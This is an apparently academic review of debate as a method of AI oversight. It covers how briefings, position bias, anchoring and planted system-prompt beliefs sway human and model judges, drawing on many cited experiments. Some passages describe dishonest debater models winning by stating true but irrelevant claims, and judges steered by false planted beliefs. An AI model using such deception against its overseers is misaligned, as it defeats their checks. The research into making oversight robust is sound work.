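Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who read an AI system's opinion before researching a question. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and, over several weeks, gave each of them 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each of two answers, then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then gave new probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave final probabilities.

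GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants ended up right on about 74%, so they would have done as well by copying its answers. Their research moved them further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. But even when GPT-4 was wrong, they were more confident in its answer after the research than before. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

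Finding no contradiction justifies only a limited increase in confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right 75% of the time, and that a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Confidence should then rise from 75% to 82% if the search finds no contradiction, and drop to 43% if it finds one. Across all the wrong answers, confidence would average 66%, lower than before the search. Recchia's participants became more confident on average, so they probably gave too much weight to finding nothing or searched in ways that could not have exposed the error. Alternatively, they may have trusted GPT-4 less than its record warranted at first, and then corrected for this.

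Half the participants also received six questions to guide their research on each problem, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer. Their accuracy was 73%, not significantly different overall from the others' 74%. For the problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Like the students who learned the Supreme Court's five factors, participants who received the questions had background that often pointed them to the wrong details.

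A visible answer is direct evidence, unlike a neutral briefing. A judge who knows nothing else should become 75% sure of an answer from a source that is right 75% of the time, but a definition alone should not change their opinion. An answer also gives people something to confirm, which a glossary does not. Recchia's participants could check GPT-4's claims one at a time and count each success in its favour. The difference shrinks when a reader can work out an answer from the briefing, as with a page stating that melting ice does not change the water level.

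The participants also had to find the flaw in GPT-4's answer themselves, in fields they did not know, whereas in a debate the other side is supposed to find it for them. The experiment therefore shows that people who are given an answer are poor at finding what is wrong with it, but they might still accept a good objection if someone showed it to them.

Recchia and colleagues came closer to testing that in a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who could chat with an older model, GPT-3.5, before answering. The model alone scored 75%, and people who chatted with it scored 69%, which was significantly worse. People who also saw an argument for each answer, without replies to the opposing argument, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. Seeing both sides may have helped a little.

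### Asking for an opinion before the debate

Michael, Rahman, Carro and Recchia all asked participants for their opinion at the start, which they needed to measure how many people changed their minds. But stating an opinion may make people feel bound to defend it, and none of the four teams included a comparison group that wasn't asked.

Judges were willing to change an opinion they had already stated. In the COVID-19 experiment, the single consultant contradicted the judge's first answer in 223 sessions, and the judge switched in about 60% of them. When the consultant agreed with the first answer, judges switched in only 14% of sessions. Many of the switches were mistakes, since judges whose first answer was right abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

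After debates, far fewer judges switched answers, about 26% both in the COVID-19 experiment and across Carro's three groups. A judge who hears both sides usually hears some support for their first answer as well as objections to it, and so has less reason to change it. The lower rate therefore does not have to mean that debate makes people stubborn.

Khan's judges in the non-interactive debates read the transcript and gave a verdict at the end. In a separate condition, Khan's team measured accuracy without a debate by asking people to answer from the question alone. Khan's judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for Michael's judges when GPT-4 was the debater. But Khan's later study used a newer model and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech, so the difference can't show the effect of asking judges for an answer before the debate.

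Carro's procedure may have encouraged consistent answers more than the others did, because participants chose a general statement immediately before the specific one. Their two choices matched about 67% of the time. Someone who has just agreed that working quantum computers do not exist will find it awkward to then predict thousands of them by 2030. Some of the link between general beliefs and first answers may therefore come from the order of the questions. In Michael's experiment, unlike Carro's, asking judges for their probabilities also let the debaters see them and adjust their arguments.

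If an experiment on briefings asked judges to pick an answer after the briefing but before the debate, they would commit themselves to whichever answer the briefing had made them favor. If that commitment lasted, the briefing would seem to anchor judges more than it does when they go straight from it to the debate. Asking only a random half of the judges in each group for this early answer would reveal the problem.

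## Order effects and planted beliefs in language-model judges

A language model can judge the same debate transcript hundreds of times with no memory of earlier readings, which a person cannot do. Researchers can therefore rearrange the text and see whether the verdict changes, and it often does.

### Position bias and how researchers measure it

Position bias is a model judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. It became widely known in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of test conversations on which models grade other models' answers. Strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but their choice could depend on which answer they read first. The usual remedy, described in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers.

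One measure of position bias is how often the judge picks the answer shown first, which should be about half the time if the better answer comes first in half the comparisons. Another is consistency after swapping, or how often the judge picks the same answer when the order is reversed. A study needs both measures because a judge that picks by position alone, choosing the first answer on some questions and the second on others, could pick the first answer 50% of the time and still reverse itself after every swap.

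Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 questions, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. Position bias may not fully explain the GPT-4o-mini result. Yagubyan describes shuffling the two answers between trials. With shuffling, a judge that chose by content would have picked the first position about half the time on every question, but the judges usually gave the same letter in nearly all 50 trials. Either they chose by position almost regardless of content, favouring the first on some questions and the second on others, or each letter stayed with the same answer across trials, and GPT-4o-mini's count of 21 partly reflects which answers it preferred.

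The same model, GPT-4o-mini, showed the opposite bias when it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). It chose the second slot in 273 of the 300 cases where it picked the same slot before and after the summaries were swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in 794 of 795 such cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash split 68 to 38. Researchers therefore can't use the bias measured in one study to correct for a model's bias in another.

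Position bias can appear even when a judge scores a single text. Xu, Hirasawa and their co-authors asked six open-weight models to choose a score from a list of five descriptions, and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first position, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. Averaging over several orders always balanced the positions, but it clearly improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges with a strong bias.

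The effect of swapping the answers also varies widely. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight models compared answers containing advertisements, swapping the order led to inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average and 24% of the time for the most consistent judge. Some of this inconsistency is noise, because a model can change its verdict between two runs of an identical prompt. A swap test therefore needs repeated runs in the same order for comparison. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) cites smaller biases in frontier models than in judges in production use, although its own three judges showed no clear link between capability and bias. Debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, and in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a much stronger position bias than GPT-4 Turbo, which was about as biased as the human judges.

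The experiment most like a debate is in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). It gave 20 model set-ups the facts of 15 legal appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, along with an argument from each side. Four other models had written the arguments, and every model judge was swayed to some extent by which of them argued for which side. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

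Suttle and Lillis also point out that a judge can seem hard to persuade for opposite reasons. It may have its own view of the case, or it may be unable to compare the arguments and rely on something irrelevant, such as position. Their extra trials, some of which varied the order of the parties, suggest that at least some of the models had trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones. Likewise, if verdicts hardly respond to the debate after a briefing, the briefing may have anchored the judge, or the judge may have been ignoring the arguments all along. Researchers can tell which by checking whether the verdicts of judges without a briefing respond to the debate.

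### The last word in a debate

The order of speeches in a debate and the order of answers can have separate effects on a judge. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) used online debates selected so that the side that spoke last had won the audience's vote in exactly half of them, but GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 816 of 1,284 debates, or 64%. It also tended to pick whichever side was named second in the prompt's closing question. When the prompt called the sides "1" and "−1" instead of "A" and "B", GPT-3.5 picked "−1" in most debates, regardless of which side spoke last.

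A last-speaker advantage appeared again in debates between newer models. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated in pairs on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. These questions have no agreed answer, so the result shows a bias toward the second speaker but not how many mistakes it causes.

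The second debater in that format has two advantages. The judge reads their speech last, and they can answer the opponent's speech from the same round. Swapping the order of the speeches can't separate these advantages, because the rebuttal would then come before the speech it answers. The debaters can switch positions and argue again, but that produces a new debate with different speeches.

Simultaneous rounds, which Carro and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments, solve the problem because the two speeches in a round can be swapped and still make sense. A study of briefings should use them too, or researchers may mistake the effect of the last speech for an effect of the briefing.

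Speaking first helps under a different procedure. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had three models answer multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds and took the majority answer, with no judge. When a strong model spoke after two weaker ones, it had less influence and the group was less accurate than when it spoke before them. The first speaker in such a group shapes what the others write, whereas a judge only reads finished speeches. *When Order Matters* cites another team's finding that later texts count for more when the texts stay fixed and only their order changes.

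Human judges may lean towards the first speaker. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. When the true side spoke first, 63% were right, compared with 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier to judge.

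### Why swapping the debaters does not remove a briefing's influence

Many debate experiments show the judge each debate in both orders and average the results. This corrects for position bias, but it may not correct for other order effects, such as the effect of a briefing at the top of the prompt.

A simple model shows why it doesn't. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe a judge's choice between two texts as a preference for the content plus a preference for a slot, both in log-odds. Let q be the judge's preference for the arguments for answer X, and b its preference for whatever comes first:

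X's debater first: log-odds of choosing X = q + b

X's debater second: log-odds of choosing X = q − b

Swapping the debaters changes which slot the content preference favors but not which slot the position bias favors. Averaging the two lines therefore cancels the position bias and leaves q.

Now put a briefing before the speeches, and let g be its pull towards X. The swap moves the speeches but leaves the briefing where it was, with the same words and the same lean:

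X's debater first: log-odds of choosing X = q + g + b

X's debater second: log-odds of choosing X = q + g − b

The average is q + g. Averaging cancels the slot preference but leaves the briefing's full effect, because the briefing shifts the judge toward the same answer whichever slot it is in.

For the ice-cube question, suppose (with invented figures) that the arguments favour the correct answer, "stays the same", by 0.5 and the judge favours the first slot by 0.8. A poorly balanced briefing mentions that the ice settles lower once the air escapes but leaves out the weight of the air, so it pushes the judge towards "rises".

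| Briefing | Correct when the honest debater is first | Correct when the honest debater is second | Average | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 43% | 61% | 46% |
| Pull of 1 towards "rises" | 57% | 21% | 39% | 46% |
| Pull of 3 towards "rises" | 15% | 4% | 10% | 82% |

The mild briefing turns a judge that is usually right into one that is usually wrong, but its consistency on the swap test stays exactly the same. The strong briefing makes the judge look far more reliable on that test, because the judge now answers "rises" whoever speaks first. A researcher who selected judges for consistency on the test would choose the one anchored by the strong briefing.

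A briefing that leads the judge to favour one side could change how the judge reads the opening speech more than how it reads later ones. The briefing's effect would then differ between the two speaking orders, and swapping the order would average the two effects without removing either.

Moving the briefing is one way to test for its influence. If the briefing shifts the judge's log-odds by 1.0 when it comes before the speeches and by 0.4 when it comes after them, the timing effect is the difference, 0.6. Comparing the two positions does not detect the other 0.4, because it is present in both.

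An experimenter can separate a briefing's pull from the judge's view of the debate by pairing briefings that lean opposite ways. One version might mention that the ice settles lower, and the other that melting doesn't change the ice's weight. Both statements are true, but they suggest different answers. If the two leans are equally strong, the judge's log-odds are q + g with one briefing and q − g with the other, where g is the briefing's pull and q is the judge's log-odds without it. The average of the two results is q, and half the difference is g. The leans will rarely match exactly, so the experimenter should measure them beforehand on separate judges.

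Testing both speech orders, both places for the briefing and both leans takes eight prompts per debate. Yagubyan found that, on average, it took a majority vote of 11 runs to match the verdict of 50 runs 95% of the time. Running each prompt 11 times would produce 88 verdicts per debate. That is practical with models, since Carro's team analysed more than 75,000 model judgments in 2026.

### Anchoring on scores, labels and records

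Language models also show something like anchoring, the human tendency to shift a judgement towards a number seen earlier. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed.

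On a creative-writing task that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 went from almost always giving a 5 to almost always giving a 4 when shown an earlier score, and it made little difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. In ordinary anchoring, the lower score would have had a stronger effect. The model may have responded to the fact that someone had already given the text a failing score. Some movement was reasonable, because the model wasn't told that the score was random, and a genuine earlier score would have been evidence.

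Showing the judge an answer early more clearly harms accuracy. The same team had GPT-4.1 label messages from a compliance system and checked its answers against human labels. Of 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 labelled 22% correctly when it saw only the message and 11% when it also saw the wrong label. For another 219, the researchers attached a wrong label of their own, and accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on about one in ten of the messages it had previously labelled correctly. A neutral briefing should therefore contain no such label.

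Telling the judge to disregard the earlier evaluation removed the loss of accuracy on those 219 messages, but it did not reduce the fall in the scores GPT-4.1 gave a summary. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased that fall from 0.43 points to 0.63.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested four models that used a supplied record to check whether documents were up to date. The models missed faults where the record had gaps. When the prompt said that the record might be incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of those faults again, but their false alarms also returned to about the level they had shown with no record. They seem to have stopped relying on the record altogether instead of checking it item by item. The fourth judge, Gemma, caught at most 5 of the 24 faults however the prompt described the record. A note saying "this briefing may be incomplete" could likewise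 lead a judge to disregard the good parts of the briefing along with the bad.

The influence of early text also depends on how uncertain the judge is. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models with low confidence follow anchors even when their own answers are accurate, while confidently wrong models can resist them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a similar pattern across 12 models, whose judgments of a fixed item shifted with the tone of earlier turns in the conversation, most of all when they were unsure about the item. Debate is for questions the judge can't settle alone, which is where early text should have the most influence.

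Early material can also push verdicts away from it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* varied what the model saw about earlier, different cases and found that their outcomes and their facts pushed the new decision in opposite directions. The facts worked by contrast, much as an average essay looks worse after an excellent one. A briefing that included a strong argument as an example could therefore make a debater's similar argument look weak.

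Small changes in the test can also change the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with anchoring, using 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, anchor distance, delivery method and other choices. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found "sticky early impressions" in model jurors in a simulated criminal trial, but the jurors were reacting to a defendant's emotional statement, which is quite different from weighing technical arguments.

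### Judges told what to believe

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues come closest to testing whether opening text can fix a model judge's opinion in a debate. The researchers reused the topics, statements and debater model from their experiments with human judges. Before each debate, they put a general belief about the topic in the judge's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The belief was true for half the judges and false for the rest. The judges again answered before and after the debate, and the researchers ran every debate with the speeches in both orders.

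As with the human judges, d′ measures how well the judge can tell whether its belief leads to the right answer, and a more negative c means a stronger lean towards the belief. The table's last two columns, and the true-belief rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Correct with a false belief, before → after debate | Correct with a true belief, before → after | All judges, before → after | d′ | c |
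|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 52.3% → 50.8% | 0.25 → 0.11 | −1.24 → −1.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 51.5% → 52.5% | 0.13 → 0.98 | −1.03 → −2.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% | 50.3% → 60.1% | 0.07 → about 2.0 | −1.84 → about −1.8 |

Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 follow its planted belief slightly more often, whether the belief was true or false. When the belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. That is a difference of about ten judgments in 198, drawn from only 100 questions, so chance may explain some of it. But every panel of judges that Carro's team tested also moved towards the planted belief. In panels of three Claude judges with false beliefs, for example, accuracy fell from 10.9% to 3.9% after the debate.

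GPT-5.2 moved much further towards its belief. Its d′ also rose, but that figure is fragile because it depends on a single wrong answer among the judges with true beliefs. With three wrong answers, it would have been 0.57 instead of 0.98. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the clearest learning, since its lean hardly changed while it became much better at detecting when the belief was false. But four out of five Gemini judges with a false belief were still wrong at the end, compared with a little over half of the people with one.

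A single consultant swayed Claude more than two debaters did. In consultancy, Claude's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it held a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% when it held a true one. The consultant argued for each answer in turn, so Claude sometimes heard only the case against its belief, whereas a debate always includes a speech supporting that belief.

That speech gave the planted belief unusually strong support in this experiment. Carro's team told the debaters to argue in line with the two general statements, so one debater always based its case on the same claim that appeared in the judge's instructions. The judge saw the claim twice, from what looked like two sources, and could have counted it twice. A neutral briefing would match one side's case this closely only if its writer had chosen the facts badly.

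A planted belief is also a harsher test than a briefing in other ways. Without a planted belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly before any debate, so it already knew most of the facts that it denied when given a false one. Developers train models to follow system prompts, and a model told that it holds a view may keep to it as a role. The results don't distinguish this obedience from anchoring. A briefing page on displacement gives the model information about water without telling it what it believes.

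Even without a planted belief, debate had mixed effects on judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068), and three other commercial models showed no significant change. These judges had little room to improve. Smaller open-weight models had more, but all three that Carro's team tested became less accurate after the debate. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, the only significant drop among them. No opening text had anchored that judge, so a researcher who briefed it and found poor accuracy after the debate could easily blame the briefing for harm that the arguments had done.

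## What background information does for language-model judges

Several studies have measured how model judges' accuracy changes when they are given extra information instead of a planted belief. The effect depends largely on what the judge lacked beforehand.

### When the judge lacks a text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with no debate on nine sets of 128 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models served as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge could not see. On these questions, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, more accurate than answering alone. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves, without a debate.

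Five other sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, had no article, so the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), had no significant effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it in knowledge or skill.

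In experiments that hide the source text from the judge, much of debate's benefit may come from showing the judge parts of that text. Kenton and colleagues point to a finding by Khan's team that judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. A briefing containing the same passages would raise accuracy but leave the debaters less to contribute.

Measuring both effects takes two comparisons. The first gives the presence effect on judges' accuracy after a debate. The second compares how much debate adds (accuracy after a debate minus accuracy with no debate) for judges with a briefing and for judges without one. The figures in the table are invented and assume the judge has no preference for either answer.

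| Background given to the judge | Correct, no debate | Correct, after debate | Debate adds | Debate adds to d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.84 |
| Summary of the hidden text | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 0.39 |
| Glossary | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 1.22 |

The summary gives the highest final accuracy but reduces debate's contribution to a third. The glossary does little by itself, but it makes the debate more useful because the judge can follow the speeches. The last column uses d′ because accuracy has a ceiling. A rise from 80% to 90% is ten points, but in d′ it is slightly larger than the fifteen-point rise from 60% to 75%. Detecting a change in debate's contribution also takes about twice as many judgements per group as detecting an equally large difference between two groups.

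The summary should satisfy someone who only wants correct answers. It is less useful for testing whether debate can supervise systems that know more than any briefing writer, because the judge gets most answers right without the debate. Kenton and colleagues did not run debates in which the judge had the article, so their results don't measure how much the debaters would still have added.

Researchers read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, half of them about logic puzzles and half about common misconceptions. Twelve of the errors came from the judge's faulty logic, six from ambiguous questions, three from poor arguments by the honest debater, two from inattention and only one from a lack of outside information. In the logic puzzles, the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge then overlooked. A briefing might have cleared up some of the ambiguous questions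 but would probably not have prevented most of these errors. The sample understates the value of background information, though, because logic puzzles supply all their premises.

### When the judge lacks the vocabulary

The closest test of a glossary comes from work on chatbot safety. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. One set contained 194 English requests with slang or references from after July 2024, which most of the models had probably not seen in training. In one condition, the model also got a short explanation of the unfamiliar term. The explanation did not state whether the request was safe, so it was neutral in the same sense as a briefing.

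The explanations raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are unsafe with the share of unsafe requests that the judge flags. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations. Some weaker models, including Llama 70B, came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given the explanations. This is encouraging for debate, where the judge is usually weaker than the debaters.

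Explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit on a second set, which contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges could already interpret the terms. Judges changed their verdicts about half as often on this set as on the new slang, and more often in both sets when a request contained rare words. Explanations taken from other requests did little harm.

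Explanations may help less when a familiar word or phrase has an unfamiliar meaning. "Learn Chinese" is sports slang aimed at poor players, implying that they may end up playing in China. No judge changed its verdict on a request containing this phrase after reading the explanation, perhaps because the request also made sense with the ordinary meaning. This is only one example, though, and a judge whose first verdict was right had no reason to change it. "Displacement" could cause the same problem in the ice-cube debate, since a judge might rely on the word's everyday meaning.

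The gain in F1 may not be entirely a gain in sensitivity, because F1 can also rise when a judge becomes more willing to call requests unsafe. Irrelevant explanations did not produce the gain, so it was not just an effect of adding text. Alloula and colleagues put the explanation after the request, so they measured the effect of having an explanation, not the effect of when the judge reads it. A general briefing in a debate would probably help less, because people wrote each explanation for the request it accompanied and nobody was arguing for the wrong answer.

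Background may fail when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Alloula and colleagues redefined "unsafe" in ways that should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on the multilingual set, but the judges changed only about 5%. The judges responded more than twice as strongly when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", so they could apply the new definitions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) similarly reports that judges often fail to follow a supplied answer that contradicts their training, although the researchers had deliberately swapped in wrong answers.

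Model judges followed planted beliefs far more readily, perhaps because Carro and colleagues presented each belief as the judge's own. Without a planted belief, model judges got about 80% of the questions right. A briefing could improve accuracy only on the other 20%, and some of those errors may come from false beliefs that the judge would defend.

### When correct background lowers accuracy

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on the information it is given. Three models judged 1,100 claims about documents. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims they flagged and the share of sound claims they did not flag. Supplying the document made far more difference than using a more expensive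 model, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then looked for errors in 632 sentences from news summaries. Sometimes it also saw the original article, a correct human-written summary, or both. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the rounded flagging rates, and a more negative c means the judge flags sentences more readily.

| What the judge also saw | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
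|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.63 | −1.16 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 1.49 | −0.25 |
| Correct summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.61 | −1.34 |
| Article and correct summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.95 | −1.00 |

The article made the judge much better at telling faulty sentences from correct ones, and much less inclined to flag sentences as faulty. Adding the correct summary undid most of this, even though everything the judge had read was true. It removed 82% of the gain in precision, the share of flagged sentences that were faulty, and a little over 60% of the gain in d′, a measure of how well the judge told the two kinds of sentence apart.

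Kumar and colleagues attribute this to news articles having many acceptable summaries. If a correct sentence covers something the human-written summary left out, the judge finds no support for it in that summary and flags it, even though the article would have confirmed it. Comparing two short texts is also easier than searching a long one, which may be why the judge seemed to rely on the summary even when it also had the article.

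On questions with a single right answer, judges were more accurate when they were given that answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no background, 0.852 with the relevant facts and 0.919 with the correct answer alone. Adding the answer to the facts raised accuracy by about five points. But a debate judge can't have the correct answer in advance, and part of the benefit arose because a judge can mark a correct answer as right simply by seeing that it matches the one supplied.

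The news result is more relevant to briefings, which may explain only one of several valid ways to reason about a question. A briefing on the ice cube would probably use Archimedes' principle. An honest debater could argue instead that, in a straight-sided glass, the water pressure on the bottom depends only on the total weight of the contents. Melting doesn't change that weight, so it can't change the depth. A judge who compares this sound argument with the briefing might reject it because the briefing doesn't mention pressure.

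*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of fixation in six models. Reference answers raised the judges' accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 points on ordinary pairs of answers, but the judges also marked down valid solutions that differed from the reference. Judges given a scoring guide tended to overlook qualities it did not mention.

Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came before the results. They do report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar they had set. Two repeat runs gave almost the same result for the article with the correct summary, but all the runs used the same judge model and the same set of summaries. The judge also read each item three times, and an item counted as flagged if any reading produced a complaint, which inflates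 the flagging rates throughout the table.

Unrelated text did more harm in this study than in the chatbot study. When the judge got the source for a different answer, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the right source cut them to 7.5. This is probably because the judge was supposed to check the answer against the source, so with the wrong source almost everything looked unsupported. The unrelated text in the chatbot study was a definition of a word that didn't appear in the request, which is much easier to ignore.

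The relevance of the background information mattered more than its length. In a test with 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, or about 11% of the source. The judge still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, and made slightly more false complaints. When they removed those sentences and kept the rest, false complaints nearly tripled. The researchers already had the claims when they chose the sentences, whereas a briefing writer would not have them.

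### Checking a claim or taking it on trust

Even accurate, relevant background can mislead a judge who uses it badly. In a 2026 experiment posted on an online forum, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries. The debaters had a page of facts about each one. The judge did not have the page, but it could send a few of the debaters' claims to a fact-checker. The fact-checker was another copy of the same model that had the page and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

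| Judge | Dishonest side wins, no queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, three per question. The increase for the larger judge is too big to be chance. The increase for the smaller judge is less certain, particularly since debates on the same question are not independent.

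About 60% of the larger judge's new errors happened because the fact-checker wrongly contradicted the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The page recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case.

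The experiment did not fairly test whether background helps. The fact-checker was unreliable, and the larger judge was already right 98% of the time, so more information could hardly improve its score. The larger judge made no errors with 20 queries, but that result covers only 39 debates, in which a judge with a 1.9% error rate would be expected to make fewer than one error. The judge also never received the whole page, which would have been closer to a briefing.

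A judge with a good briefing could easily make the smaller judge's mistake. A dishonest debater in the ice-cube debate could begin by correctly stating Archimedes' principle, which both sides accept. The judge finds it in the briefing, decides that this debater knows the physics, and believes the next claim, that the water must rise.

Elasky and colleagues studied how judges treat an opponent's objections. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy in five pairs of models, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

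Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and had no significant effect in the other two. One of the gains shrank to seven points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less after reading a critic's argument. For example, among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, GPT-OSS-20B did its own checking in 82% of those reached after consultancy but only 31% of those reached after debate. After debate, it often only summarised what the critic had said.

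Five pairs are too few to make the result more than a plausible hypothesis. In each pair, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The three pairs that improved were also the most capable.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their less formal account, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two cases that suggest what a briefing could and couldn't do. In one, a program had to build a tree of n connected points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number, s, where a branch is a point and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because a tree with one point at the top and all the others directly below it has one branch of size n and n − 1 branches of size 1. The solver's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge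 accepted the program. When a critic gave the correct minimum and the example of n = 3 and s = 3, the judge worked through the example, found that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

A briefing that gave the formula 2n − 1 might have let the judge find the error without the critic. Accuracy would then have gone up, and debate would have improved it less.

In the other problem, the program gave the wrong output for n = 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrongly recorded in a table of checks that the code had a special rule for zero, and then dismissed the objection. The judge already had the code and the correct objection, so a page of background would probably not have helped.

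### Testing a briefing before using it

Together, these results suggest that a briefing should help a model judge if it fills a real gap in the judge's knowledge, bears on the point in dispute, and gives the judge something to check the arguments against. Researchers can test for each of these conditions before running a large experiment.

Researchers can check for a gap in the judge's background knowledge by asking it to explain the important terms and apply them to an easy case, without a briefing or debate. A definition alone isn't enough, since a model may recite Archimedes' principle and still misapply it. They should also compare the accuracy of the briefed judge and the debater model, each working alone. If the two are equally accurate, the briefing may have removed the debater's advantage over the judge, which Elasky and colleagues found debate depends on.

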